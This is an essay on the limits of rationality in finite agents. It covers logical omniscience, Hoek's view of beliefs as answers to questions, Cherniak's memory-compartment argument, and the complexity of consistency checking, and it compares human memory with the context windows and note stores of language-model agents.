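Even if Evnine is right, he shows only that certain abilities are universal, and an agent can fail to use an ability. Cherniak's mathematician, who had proved p and knew that p implied q but had not noticed q, was capable of modus ponens. Evnine also proposes to call a consequence universally obvious if it follows by an inference that is basic to a concept every rational creature must have. He concedes that this kind of obviousness has no degrees. It could give Dennett a minimum for rational creatures,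 but it would not rank the inferences beyond that minimum.

### How easy steps add up

Even if everyone agreed on a short list of easy inferences, requiring a rational agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs by those inferences could commit it to believing very hard theorems. The requirement would also apply to the new beliefs, and to whatever followed from those, and the proof of a very hard theorem can consist entirely of easy steps. With enough rules on the list, the agent's beliefs would have to be deductively closed.

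Rasmussen concludes that we cannot expect the knowledge of an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle, apart from the trivial one that the agent knows what it knows. But he thinks a good theory must leave room for competent reasoning. Someone who knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, should be able to work out that it is cold.

Cherniak's condition avoids the problem because it requires an agent to make only some inferences, and he expected people to make fewer of the difficult ones. Anyone who wants to replace "some" with a definite rule still faces the problem.

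In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024), Daniel Hoek looks for such a rule. He limits it to inferences that take no effort, because even small efforts add up over many steps. The clearest example is going from a conjunction to one of its parts. If Jill believes that tigers and zebras are striped, she already believes that tigers are striped. Repeating this step adds no effort, because the parts of a part are also parts of the whole.

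Even this rule leads to trouble in the standard models of belief, as one of Hoek's examples shows. Joe believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, but he has not worked out that there are 156 eggs. Nobody would call him irrational for that. Yet the following claims, each of them attractive, cannot all be true:

- If two beliefs are logically equivalent, they are the same belief.
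- A rational agent who believes "p and q" also believes p and believes q.
- A rational agent can believe p without believing everything that p entails.

To see the conflict, let p be Joe's belief about the cartons, and let q be the claim that there are 156 eggs.

1. Since p entails q, whenever p is true, "p and q" is true too. And whenever "p and q" is true, so is p. The two are therefore equivalent.
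2. By the first claim, Joe's belief that p is also a belief that p and q.
3. By the second claim, Joe believes q.

The same argument works for anything a belief entails, so its conclusion contradicts the third claim. Models that treat a belief as a set of possible worlds include the first claim, because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds. In these models, an agent that believes both parts of every conjunction it believes also believes every consequence of each individual belief.

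Hoek extends the argument to inferences with several premises. Suppose a₁, …, aₙ together entail b. Each premise aᵢ is equivalent to "(b or aᵢ) and aᵢ", and joining the first halves of all the premises gives something equivalent to b. On this view, every proof only repeats parts of its premises and joins them. Proving Fermat's last theorem from the nine axioms of arithmetic that Hoek uses would take eight joinings, but so would proving that 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, or that multiplication is commutative in general. The number of joinings therefore cannot explain why Fermat's last theorem took centuries to prove.

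### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek gives up the first claim. Following the philosopher Seth Yalcin and others, he holds that a belief is an answer to a particular question. Someone can believe that Paul is going to Paris next week as an answer to "When is Paul going to Paris?" or as an answer to "Where is Paul going next week?" These are different beliefs, even though they are true in the same circumstances.

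In this model, a question is a way of dividing up all the possibilities. Each cell of the division corresponds to one complete answer, so "What month is it?" has twelve cells. A belief consists of a question Q and a set A of its cells, and it is true if the actual world is in one of the cells in A. Someone who believes that it is March or April has divided the possibilities into months and ruled out ten of them.

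A question is part of a larger question if every complete answer to the larger one settles the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", since any date includes a month. Each cell of the smaller question is made up of whole cells of the larger one. Belief A is part of belief B if B entails A and A's question is part of B's question. For example, "it is March" is part of "it is 13 March".

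Hoek sets two conditions for minimal rationality. An agent's beliefs about a question must match its beliefs about each part of that question, and it must not believe an outright absurdity. The matching works in both directions. If Amy believes that it is 13 March, she also believes that it is March. If she knows that Beth lives at number 22, but cannot decide between 22 Broad Street and 22 High Street, she has no settled belief about which street Beth lives on.

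The argument about Joe now fails at its second step. The belief that Zed is a zebra entails that Zed is not a cleverly disguised mule, but the first answers a question about what kind of animal Zed is, while the second is also about disguise. "Zed is a zebra and not a disguised mule" therefore answers a larger question than "Zed is a zebra", so someone can believe the shorter sentence without believing the longer one, even though they are equivalent.

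The conditions also require beliefs on different subjects to agree where those subjects overlap. Hoek describes an agent's beliefs as a web of overlapping questions. A rational agent cannot believe both that Jill and Jack are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen, because the two beliefs conflict over Jill's age. But it can believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs agree where their questions overlap, so the agent may not notice that all three are inconsistent. Hoek compares this to a Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object that looks possible at each corner.

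Hawke, Özgün and Berto propose a related solution in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*. They take the content of a sentence to combine the conditions in which it is true with a topic, so equivalent sentences can again differ in content. They also assume that an agent's knowledge is split into fragments. Hoek does not use fragments, because beliefs in separate fragments need not constrain one another, and he thinks Cherniak's believers need more coherence than that.

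### Why some questions are hard

On Hoek's account, people often make deductions by asking themselves new questions. Suppose Cob believes that Hob is five foot five, and separately that Nob is five foot six. When Cob first asks himself how tall Hob and Nob are, he combines these beliefs in one answer. That answer includes "Nob is taller than Hob", so Cob now believes it, though he has received no new information about either man.

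People may be unable to ask a question because they lack a concept. Hoek borrows the example of King William, who believed that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but nobody in his time could have asked whether it could. New concepts can also help people with possibilities they could already describe. Euler had to determine whether a walk round Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. On one account, he solved the problem by asking how to represent the city as a graph, a set of points joined by lines.

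Other questions are too large. A visitor may know the way from her hotel to the main square, from the square to the museum, and from the museum to a restaurant, without realising that the restaurant is round the corner from the hotel. She can answer several small questions about the city, but not the large question of how it is laid out. London taxi drivers spend three to four years learning to answer that question for their own city. Researchers found that part of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, had grown in the trainees who succeeded. Hoek proves that a minimally rational agent with a view on every question would be ideally rational. On his account, finite agents cannot be ideally rational because they cannot have views on all questions.

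The remaining source of difficulty is knowing which question to ask. In a study by Toplak and Stanovich, participants were told that Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and that Kate is looking at George, who is married. When asked whether an unmarried person is looking at a married person, 86 per cent answered that there was not enough information to tell. The answer is yes. If Kate is married, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If Kate is unmarried, she is looking at a married person, George. The problem is easy once someone asks whether Kate is married, even though that question cannot be answered. Hoek suggests that people either do not think of the question or dismiss it as useless, perhaps because the puzzle leaves out Kate's marital status.

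This explains the Kate puzzle well, but Hoek's rule also implies that anyone minimally rational who believes both p and "either not p or q" also believes q. This amounts to modus ponens with the "if" of logic textbooks, so Hoek requires every minimally rational agent to make an inference that Cherniak would not commit himself to requiring. If the mathematician's belief that p implies q takes this form, then either she falls short of minimal rationality until she notices q, or she lacks one of the beliefs she seems to have. Cherniak's verdict, that she has both beliefs and has simply missed something, is more natural.

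The effortless steps can also add up. Take an agent that believes p₁, "either not p₁ or p₂", "either not p₂ or p₃", and so on up to p₁₀₀₀. By the rule, it must believe p₂, therefore p₃, and eventually p₁₀₀₀. The rule requires much less than deductive closure here, but a person could easily believe all the premises and never conclude p₁₀₀₀.

Joe's eggs raise a similar problem. Consider the question "How many eggs are in each carton in the box, and how many are loose?" A complete answer settles how many eggs there are in total, so the question about the total is part of this longer question. The rule therefore implies that once Joe has answered the longer question, he already believes there are 156 eggs. Hoek could reply that Joe has not yet combined his belief about the number of cartons with his belief about their size. But even after combining these beliefs, people still have to multiply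 the two numbers. Hoek's account locates all the effort in forming a view on a question, so it leaves out the work of finding what that view implies about the question's parts.

### Counting steps and charging for them

Another approach leaves an agent's current beliefs almost unrestricted and separately describes what it could infer from them. Bjerring and Skipper take this approach in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019) to model agents who are logically competent but not omniscient. They allow impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic, alongside the possible ones. If Joe has not ruled out an impossible world in which thirteen dozen eggs make 150, he does not yet believe that there are 156. They describe his competence by what he can come to believe within n steps of reasoning. This competence does not make him omniscient, because an agent that can take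 three steps may be unable to take a thousand.

The model does not specify how large n is for a given agent, or what counts as one step. The second problem had already arisen in 1960, when Nicholas Rescher called a consequence obvious if it followed in some small number of steps. Evnine objected that the number depends on which rules of inference are available. A proof that takes ten steps in one system may take only one in a system with a more powerful rule, and which rules people use, if any, is an empirical question.

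Counting steps also treats them all alike. *The logic of fast and slow thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2021) instead gives the agent limited cognitive resources. Each deliberate step uses some of these resources, while quick, automatic thinking uses none. An agent may therefore have enough for several easy inferences but not for one hard one, as Cherniak's ranking would suggest. But logic alone cannot determine how much each inference uses.

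Hoek complains that accounts of this type, which apply rules to sentences, draw the boundary arbitrarily or leave it vague. Can an agent go from "p or q" to "q or p" without effort, or apply modus ponens without effort? He adds that the form of a sentence is a poor guide to what follows from it directly. Anyone who believes that it is 8:30 pm believes that it is evening, but no simple rule about sentence structure leads from one to the other.

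The charge of arbitrariness seems too harsh if the difficulty assigned to each inference is measured. A table of how hard people find various inferences would be no more arbitrary than a table of how much weight they can lift. It would vary from person to person, as Cherniak expected, and it would give definite predictions, whereas Hoek's rule gives a single sharp boundary in what looks like the wrong place. The example of the time is a better objection because it suggests that the table would have to cover subject matter as well as logical form.

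Neither the number of steps in a proof nor the effort they take measures how hard the proof is to find. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, an agent can reach a conclusion in n steps if some chain of n steps leads there, whether or not the agent would ever think of that chain. People missed the proof of the weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture for years, though it turned out to be short. Hoek's theory includes this difficulty, but it doesn't measure how hard a question is to think of, and it leaves open how people judge which questions are worth asking. The puzzle about Jack, Kate and George takes only a few steps by any reasonable count, and each takes little effort, yet about six in seven people get it wrong.

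## What does limited memory do to a rational agent?

People often miss easy inferences because they never have the premises in mind at the same time. A mathematician who has proved p and knows that p implies q may still fail to infer q if she isn't thinking of the implication when she needs it. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak argued that a finite agent cannot be rational at all without some lapses like hers.

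Cherniak thought philosophers had overlooked the effects of limited memory because they took perfect recall for granted. Quine, for example, compared a person's beliefs to a field of force, in which a disturbance at the edge causes readjustments further in. Real beliefs do not readjust so smoothly. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria growing. Cherniak suggested that they remembered the spots as a laboratory nuisance and stored that knowledge separately from what they knew about how bacteria grow.

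### A small workspace and a large store

Cherniak took his model of memory from the psychology of his day and simplified it. Short-term memory holds whatever a person is thinking about now, though not always consciously, since a driver can steer properly while talking about something else. It has room for about six meaningful items, such as randomly chosen words, and they fade within half a minute unless the person rehearses them. All reasoning happens in short-term memory. Long-term memory holds everything else the person knows and has no practical limit on its size, but beliefs stored there cannot combine to produce new ones or affect what the person does until she recalls them, which copies them into short-term memory.

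Long-term memory is also structured. Each item is linked to others, and recall follows these links from one item to the next instead of scanning the whole store.

Cherniak gives two examples of what the model explains. In the first, Jones is working through a long derivation. He proves that a = b at one stage and that b = c at another. If someone asks him about either equation, he agrees that it is true. But when he wonders whether a = c, he cannot tell, because he is not thinking about both results at that moment.

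Smith strikes a match to see whether a dark petrol tank is empty. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, and he has lit bonfires with matches. He also knows that this match has a flame, since he would not touch the tip, and he does not want to die. On Cherniak's explanation, Smith has filed the fact that flames ignite petrol under ways of starting fires, and the match in his hand under sources of light, so when he needs light he doesn't search his memory for what he knows about starting fires.

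A defender of ideal rationality could reply that Smith briefly stopped believing that his match could start a fire. But then he must have regained the belief when he next lit a bonfire, and lost it again when he next needed to see into a dark corner. Cherniak thought it more plausible that Smith had one steady belief that sometimes failed to come to mind. This account also has the advantage of predicting that Smith will be in danger when he is looking for light.

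The model explains why Cherniak judges beliefs that a person has in mind more strictly than stored ones. If Jones were considering both equations and still denied that a = c, we would suspect that he was insincere or had not understood the question. A person can find and remove contradictions only among the beliefs she has recalled, because stored beliefs do not affect one another. In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire described a "Socratic effect", in which merely asking people to state their opinions on logically related matters makes those opinions more consistent. Cherniak argued that something like this must be true of any believer with a two-part memory. If its active beliefs were no more rational than its stored ones, nothing would keep the stored ones rational enough to count as beliefs.

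Psychologists have revised several parts of this picture. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had already replaced the single short-term store with a working memory made of several parts, including separate ones for speech and visual images. Cherniak allowed for this. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. He also treats working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory, so recalling a belief activates it without copying it. Stored items are not completely inert either, since people recognise the word "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor".

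Training also affects how much a person can keep in mind. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who had learned to repeat back nearly 80 random digits, largely by treating them as running times. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch later argued that experts can readily access far more information in their own field than the usual memory limit suggests. A firefighter would presumably not have made Smith's mistake. But Cherniak's argument requires only that people can use no more than a small part of what they know at any moment, and this is true even of experts.

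### Why a large memory has to be divided

The argument has five steps:

1. Only beliefs in short-term memory can guide what an agent does. To act even somewhat rationally, the agent must recall relevant beliefs more often than it would by chance.
2. A person's long-term memory is too large to search completely before the opportunity to act has passed.
3. She must therefore search only part of it, and choose that part better than at random.
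4. She can do this if her memory groups beliefs by subject, so that beliefs that bear on the same questions tend to come up together.
5. Beliefs in different groups will then seldom come up together, so she will overlook some useful inferences and some contradictions.

David Hume noticed the problem in the third step. He marvelled that ideas come to mind just when they become useful, and could only attribute this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak's answer is compartmentalisation, the division of stored beliefs into groups that tend to be recalled together.

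The best way to group beliefs in memory depends on what the agent wants to know. A chemist might group beliefs about petrol with those about other hydrocarbons, and a driver might group them with beliefs about oil and tyres. Contradictory beliefs are relevant to each other whatever the agent's interests, but she can hardly file them together for that reason before she has noticed the contradiction. If the groups are too large, searching even one takes too long, and if they are too small, she will often search the wrong one.

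The fourth step is the least secure, and Cherniak granted that there might be other satisfactory solutions. A library can list one book under several headings, and Smith could have linked his match to fire as well as to light. But an item linked to everything would give a search no direction. Cherniak's definition of compartments is also very loose, since two beliefs are in different compartments if they tend not to be recalled together. On that definition, almost any method of recall that favours some combinations over others will create compartments, even if it uses nothing like files. His conclusion is therefore hard to avoid, but it is also weaker than the word "compartments" suggests, because beliefs in different compartments can still sometimes be recalled together.

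Cherniak describes four ways a memory can be too badly organised to support rational action. They are easiest to see if we imagine Smith at the tank with a different memory for each one.

- **No division.** Any belief is as likely as any other to come up, so Smith may think of his sister's birthday as he leans over the tank.
- **Too many small compartments.** Smith can recall that petrol burns, or that the tank may contain petrol, but hardly ever both. The same is true of nearly everything else he knows.
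- **A few large, sealed compartments.** At work Smith has one full set of beliefs, which includes a good deal about fire, and at home he has another, which does not. In an extreme case, Cherniak thought, we would say that there were two persons.
- **The wrong grouping.** The compartments are of a reasonable number and size, but Smith has filed petrol with parsnips and Portugal because they all begin with p.

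An agent that goes far enough in any of these directions has no beliefs by Cherniak's standard. He did not calculate the limits, because they depend on things like how fast the agent can search.

Cherniak summed this up as "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." Striking the match is irrational when considered alone, but it comes from a way of organising memory that serves Smith better over his whole life than an undivided memory would. Similarly, someone who only skims most of her email will occasionally miss something important, but may still be right to skim.

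The argument shows that Smith must have some lapses, but it does not excuse this one. If his memories had been grouped slightly differently, he would have thought of the explosion and forgotten something harmless. Cherniak acknowledged that he had not shown that human memory is organised in the best possible way.

### The preface paradox

Suppose an author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her statements is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems more sensible than an author who claims to have made no mistakes. The philosopher Keith Lehrer responded in 1974 that we should not accept "at least some of my beliefs are false", because accepting it guarantees that our beliefs are inconsistent.

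Cherniak pointed out that whether a person can reasonably say that at least one of her beliefs is false depends on how many beliefs she has. It would be absurd to say "it is raining, and that is false", or to assert two things and add that one of them is false. But a person has too many beliefs to list, and she rarely compares those in different compartments of her memory, so her beliefs are very probably inconsistent already. She therefore loses little by admitting to an error somewhere, and since the admission is likely to be true, she should accept it. Trying to find and correct every mistake would be a poor use of her time.

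This is good advice, but memory cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even if the author could keep all 300 in mind and had confirmed that they were consistent with one another, she should still expect a mistake, because her evidence is fallible. Cherniak's account is more useful as a reply to Lehrer, because it shows that refusing to admit errors would not make a person's beliefs consistent.

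### Fragmented belief

Other philosophers, including David Lewis, have also divided the belief set. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalled that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs had been in overlapping fragments. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and the whole inconsistent set never guided him all at once.

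Cherniak justified division by the agent's limited resources, but Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that it can benefit even an agent with unlimited processing power, because some of the agent's ways of forming beliefs may be unreliable. If perception makes an agent believe whatever it seems to see, for example, division can stop a false belief from spreading to all the agent's other beliefs.

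Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent an agent by a table that lists which information it can use for which task. For example, most people can immediately confirm that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", but many cannot think of one when asked, so they have this information for the first task but not the second. A table for Smith would show that he can use the fact that his match has a flame to avoid burning his fingers, but not to decide whether to hold it over a petrol tank.

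Theories of fragmentation usually make each fragment consistent and deductively closed, which Cherniak does not do with his compartments. Closed fragments can account for Jones, whose two equations can go in separate fragments. Joe is harder to account for, because his single belief about the cartons already entails that there are 156 eggs. Elga and Rayo can say that Joe has the information for counting cartons but not for counting eggs, which describes his failure accurately but does not explain it. Their approach fits fairly well with Cherniak's. A table like theirs can record the gaps in what an agent can use, and his argument gives a reason to expect gaps in any large memory.

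### Language models and the case of Jones

Cherniak meant his conclusions to hold for any creature with such a memory, "of human psychology or otherwise". When he wrote, there were few other creatures to test them on, but there are now AI agents built on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Much of a model's general knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine its output. The context window is the text the model can process at one time, including the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. Many agents also have an external store of notes, and software copies a few of these into the context when they seem relevant.

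A model's context window seems comparable to short-term memory, and its weights and notes to long-term memory. If the comparison is right, a model, like Jones, should have trouble combining two facts when both are in its weights, and less trouble when both are in its context.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts. They trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then asked two-hop questions, which take two facts to answer, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs, whose facts appeared only separately in training.

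The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and usually combined them correctly when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance unless the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Their situation is very close to that of Jones, who had forgotten nothing but did not have both equations in mind. Writing "Russ is married to Hay" puts that fact into the context, where the model can use it for the next step, much as recall puts a belief into short-term memory.

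However, a model's weights are less inert than Cherniak's long-term memory. Balesni and colleagues also taught a model invented facts that mentioned real things, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala in its original training. It answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps, compared with about 65 per cent when the question named the real thing.

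Later models do better with facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions. The much older GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's two-hop score rose from 46 to 60 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question. The numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they presumably help because the model does more computation before it answers.

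In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) directly compare how well models use facts stored in their weights and facts given in context. They built chains of one to six real facts from the database Wikidata, 200 of each length. For the weights test, they used only chains whose individual facts the model could already recall. For the context test, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains. The table gives the range of scores for three families of open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron), which had to answer without written reasoning.

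| Facts to combine | Known from training only | Given in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37–64% | 100% |
| Six | 2–6% | 4–29% |

Language models clearly combine facts better when the facts are in the context, as Cherniak's model would lead us to expect, but they do so reliably only for short chains. When Detkov and colleagues gave the facts in the prompt under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and what they had learned in training, the scores for six facts rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. Jones, by contrast, gets no such help from an equation he isn't thinking about.

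### Why stored facts fail to combine

On Cherniak's account, a person fails to combine two stored beliefs because they don't recall them together. In language models, the failure depends partly on where and how the weights store a fact. A model passes each piece of text through a series of layers in one direction, so to answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, it must identify the intermediate item (Hay) early enough for later layers to look up a fact about it.

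Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on artificial facts to see where they fail at two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The models failed whenever the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. Their lower layers identified the intermediate item, but their upper layers had mostly learned to turn finished answers into output and could not use the item to look up the second fact. Sending the information through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem.

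In larger models, the way training writes a new fact into the weights also affects whether the model can use it in reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained three models on changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and tested them on two-hop questions that depended on those facts. After ordinary training, the models reproduced the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time but answered about 30 per cent of 213 two-hop questions correctly. Shi then changed the training so that the phrase "this person's country" produced nearly the same internal state as the country's name itself. Scores rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, without any training on two-hop questions. The unmodified models had scored 51 to 54 per cent on the equivalent questions about the original facts.

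Cherniak assumes that once a person recalls a belief, she can reason with it. His model therefore doesn't account for a problem in language models, which can store a fact in a form that lets them answer a direct question but do little else.

The models may nevertheless have something like a short-term memory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in its model Claude, each linked to a word the model might write. The patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. With the active patterns suppressed, Claude could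 still write fluently and recall simple facts, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

This resembles Cherniak's short-term memory more closely than the context window does, because it is small and reasoning depends on it. The fuller paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, warns against taking the comparison too far. Theories of a workspace in the brain rely on signals that travel back and forth between regions, and a language model has no such loops while it processes a piece of text.

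### Is everything in the context in mind?

A language model's context window can hold a long book, whereas short-term memory in Cherniak's account holds about six items. If the model could reason equally well with everything in its context, an agent with a modest number of notes could put them all there and would not need to divide its memory into compartments.

The evidence so far is against this. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test with 500 facts about drugs and 19 questions that each required two of them. The model answered 6 questions correctly with all 500 facts in the context, and 15 when software retrieved only the relevant facts. Nineteen questions is a small sample, but *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness. Models that could combine two premises tended to guess at random when the prompt also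 contained distracting ones.

Models also overlook contradictions in their context. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna questions about long conversation histories. With the full history in its context, the model scored 26 out of 100 on questions that involved contradictory statements. If a person had both statements in mind and still saw no conflict, we would doubt that she had understood them. But a statement in a language model's context is only available for the model to use, so the context window is more like a desk covered in papers than like short-term memory.

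### Notes and the case of Smith

The closest parallel to Smith is an agent that relies on external notes. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has mentioned a tree-nut allergy. The agent answers correctly when she asks what she is allergic to, but suggests almond flour when she asks for a macaron recipe. Its software looks for notes that resemble the request, and the allergy note does not resemble a request for macarons. The model has the information that macarons contain almonds, but it never receives the note.

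The researchers wrote 125 tasks of this kind. In another, the user has a cat and asks about lilies, which can poison cats. They inserted each fact into a long series of conversations, followed it with 38 more sessions, and then both asked a direct question about the fact and made a request that the fact should affect. When the fact was in its context, GPT-5-mini responded appropriately to 84 per cent of the requests. When a memory system had to find the fact, the best result among the six tested was 14.4 per cent. Yet the same systems answered 76 to 100 per cent of the direct questions.

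Even 14.4 per cent may overstate how well the memory systems work. One simple search tool found the relevant fact for under 1 per cent of the requests, but the model still gave acceptable answers to nearly 10 per cent, presumably because some answers are safe for everyone. However, Li and colleagues had discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the request resembled the fact too closely. Their figures therefore show how badly these systems handle the hardest connections, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

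Better search would not prevent every failure. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory configurations on questions about facts that users had mentioned, including how those facts had changed. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. The results differ, probably because these questions were about the stored facts themselves, which makes the facts much easier to find. An agent can fail by never recalling the relevant fact, as Smith did, or by not properly using a fact it could retrieve.

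Grouping the notes well also makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues let an agent sort its notes into documents by topic, link related passages, and reorganise the documents as it learned more. On 1,540 questions about long conversations, this agent answered 89 per cent correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the same model with the whole history in its context. Six other memory systems using that model scored between 56 and 86 per cent. This fits Cherniak's view that a divided memory can work better than an undivided one, and that some divisions are much worse than others.

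A second set of tests also showed a trade-off of the kind Cherniak described. Of the seven memory systems, the one that handled contradictions best, with a score of 52, had the lowest overall score. The self-organising agent had the highest overall score but scored only 37 on contradictions.

### What this means for designing agents

Cherniak's argument depends on the claim that nobody can search a large memory completely in the time available. The claim holds for software if searching a memory means thinking about each item in it. Software can compare a request with thousands of notes in a moment, but this only measures how similar the texts are. Connecting a request about macarons to a note about an allergy takes knowledge that neither text contains. To find that connection, the agent would have to run the full language model on every note, and Li and colleagues point out that this would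 give up the efficiency that made retrieval attractive. An agent with only a few dozen notes could do it, and Cherniak allowed for creatures with memories small enough to search completely.

The simplest remedy is to keep important facts in the context all the time. When Li and colleagues gave the model a short profile of the user that was always visible, its score rose from 14.4 to 68.8 per cent. An allergy belongs in such a profile. But if the profile grows too long, the clutter makes models overlook things, so the designer or the agent still has to choose what goes in it. This is a smaller version of the problem Hume noticed, except that the agent can make the choice in advance and without hurry.

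An agent that has to combine several facts should also write down its intermediate results, because the models in these experiments were much better at using a fact in their context than one in their weights. It should keep the original records as well as its summaries. When Fu and colleagues removed the agent's access to the original conversations, its accuracy fell further than when they removed the topic documents, probably because no summary can cover every possible question.

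Asking an agent what it remembers is a poor way to find out whether it will use that information. A user who asks about her allergy and gets the right answer will reasonably conclude that the agent will take the allergy into account, but it may not. She would learn more by asking for a macaron recipe and checking whether it accounts for the allergy.

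## How hard is it to keep a set of beliefs consistent?

People overlook many contradictions because the beliefs involved never come to mind together. Cherniak argued that even a creature that could keep all its beliefs in mind at once would fail to keep them consistent, because working out whether they could all be true would take too long. He made this case in his 1984 article and again in his book, using results about which problems a computer can solve and how long solving them takes.

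A test for consistency also tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because q follows from a set of premises exactly when adding not-q makes the set inconsistent. So if consistency is hard to check in general, whether a conclusion follows is just as hard to check.

### Problems that no algorithm can solve

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of sentences in first-order logic, whether the set is consistent. Turing first showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program, we can write first-order sentences that describe how it runs and add one stating that it never stops. These sentences contradict one another if the program stops, but if it runs for ever, they are all true of it and therefore consistent. An algorithm for testing consistency could therefore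 also be used to determine which programs stop, which is impossible.

An agent whose beliefs are inconsistent can still discover this by working through all the proofs that start from them, shortest first, because it will eventually reach a contradiction. If the beliefs are consistent, the search never ends, so the agent can't use it to confirm that they are.

Cherniak drew a serious objection to standard models of rationality from the theorem, but it matters less for finite agents. It shows that no single method can check every set of sentences for consistency, but not that any particular set is impossible to check. It also depends on beliefs about relations, such as "x is taller than y". An algorithm exists for beliefs that only ascribe properties, such as "x is tall". And if an agent can only hold sentences up to a certain length, it has only finitely many possible belief sets, so a table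 listing whether each one is consistent would be enough. Nobody could ever compile such a table, but that is because a finite agent lacks the time, not because of the theorem.

### Problems that take too long

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) describes a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always answer by checking every string of up to n symbols. But even with only two symbols to choose from, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, and for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Gödel wanted to know whether a much faster method existed. He thought that if it did, machines could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

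Complexity theorists measure how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and computer scientists call such a method efficient. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes exponential time. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The distinction is imperfect. As Aaronson points out, a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But most polynomial-time methods are usable in practice and most exponential-time ones are not, so computer scientists generally treat a problem as intractable if no polynomial-time method can solve it.

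Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone proposes a group, a computer can check its 44,850 pairs in a moment, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though nearly all complexity theorists believe they do.

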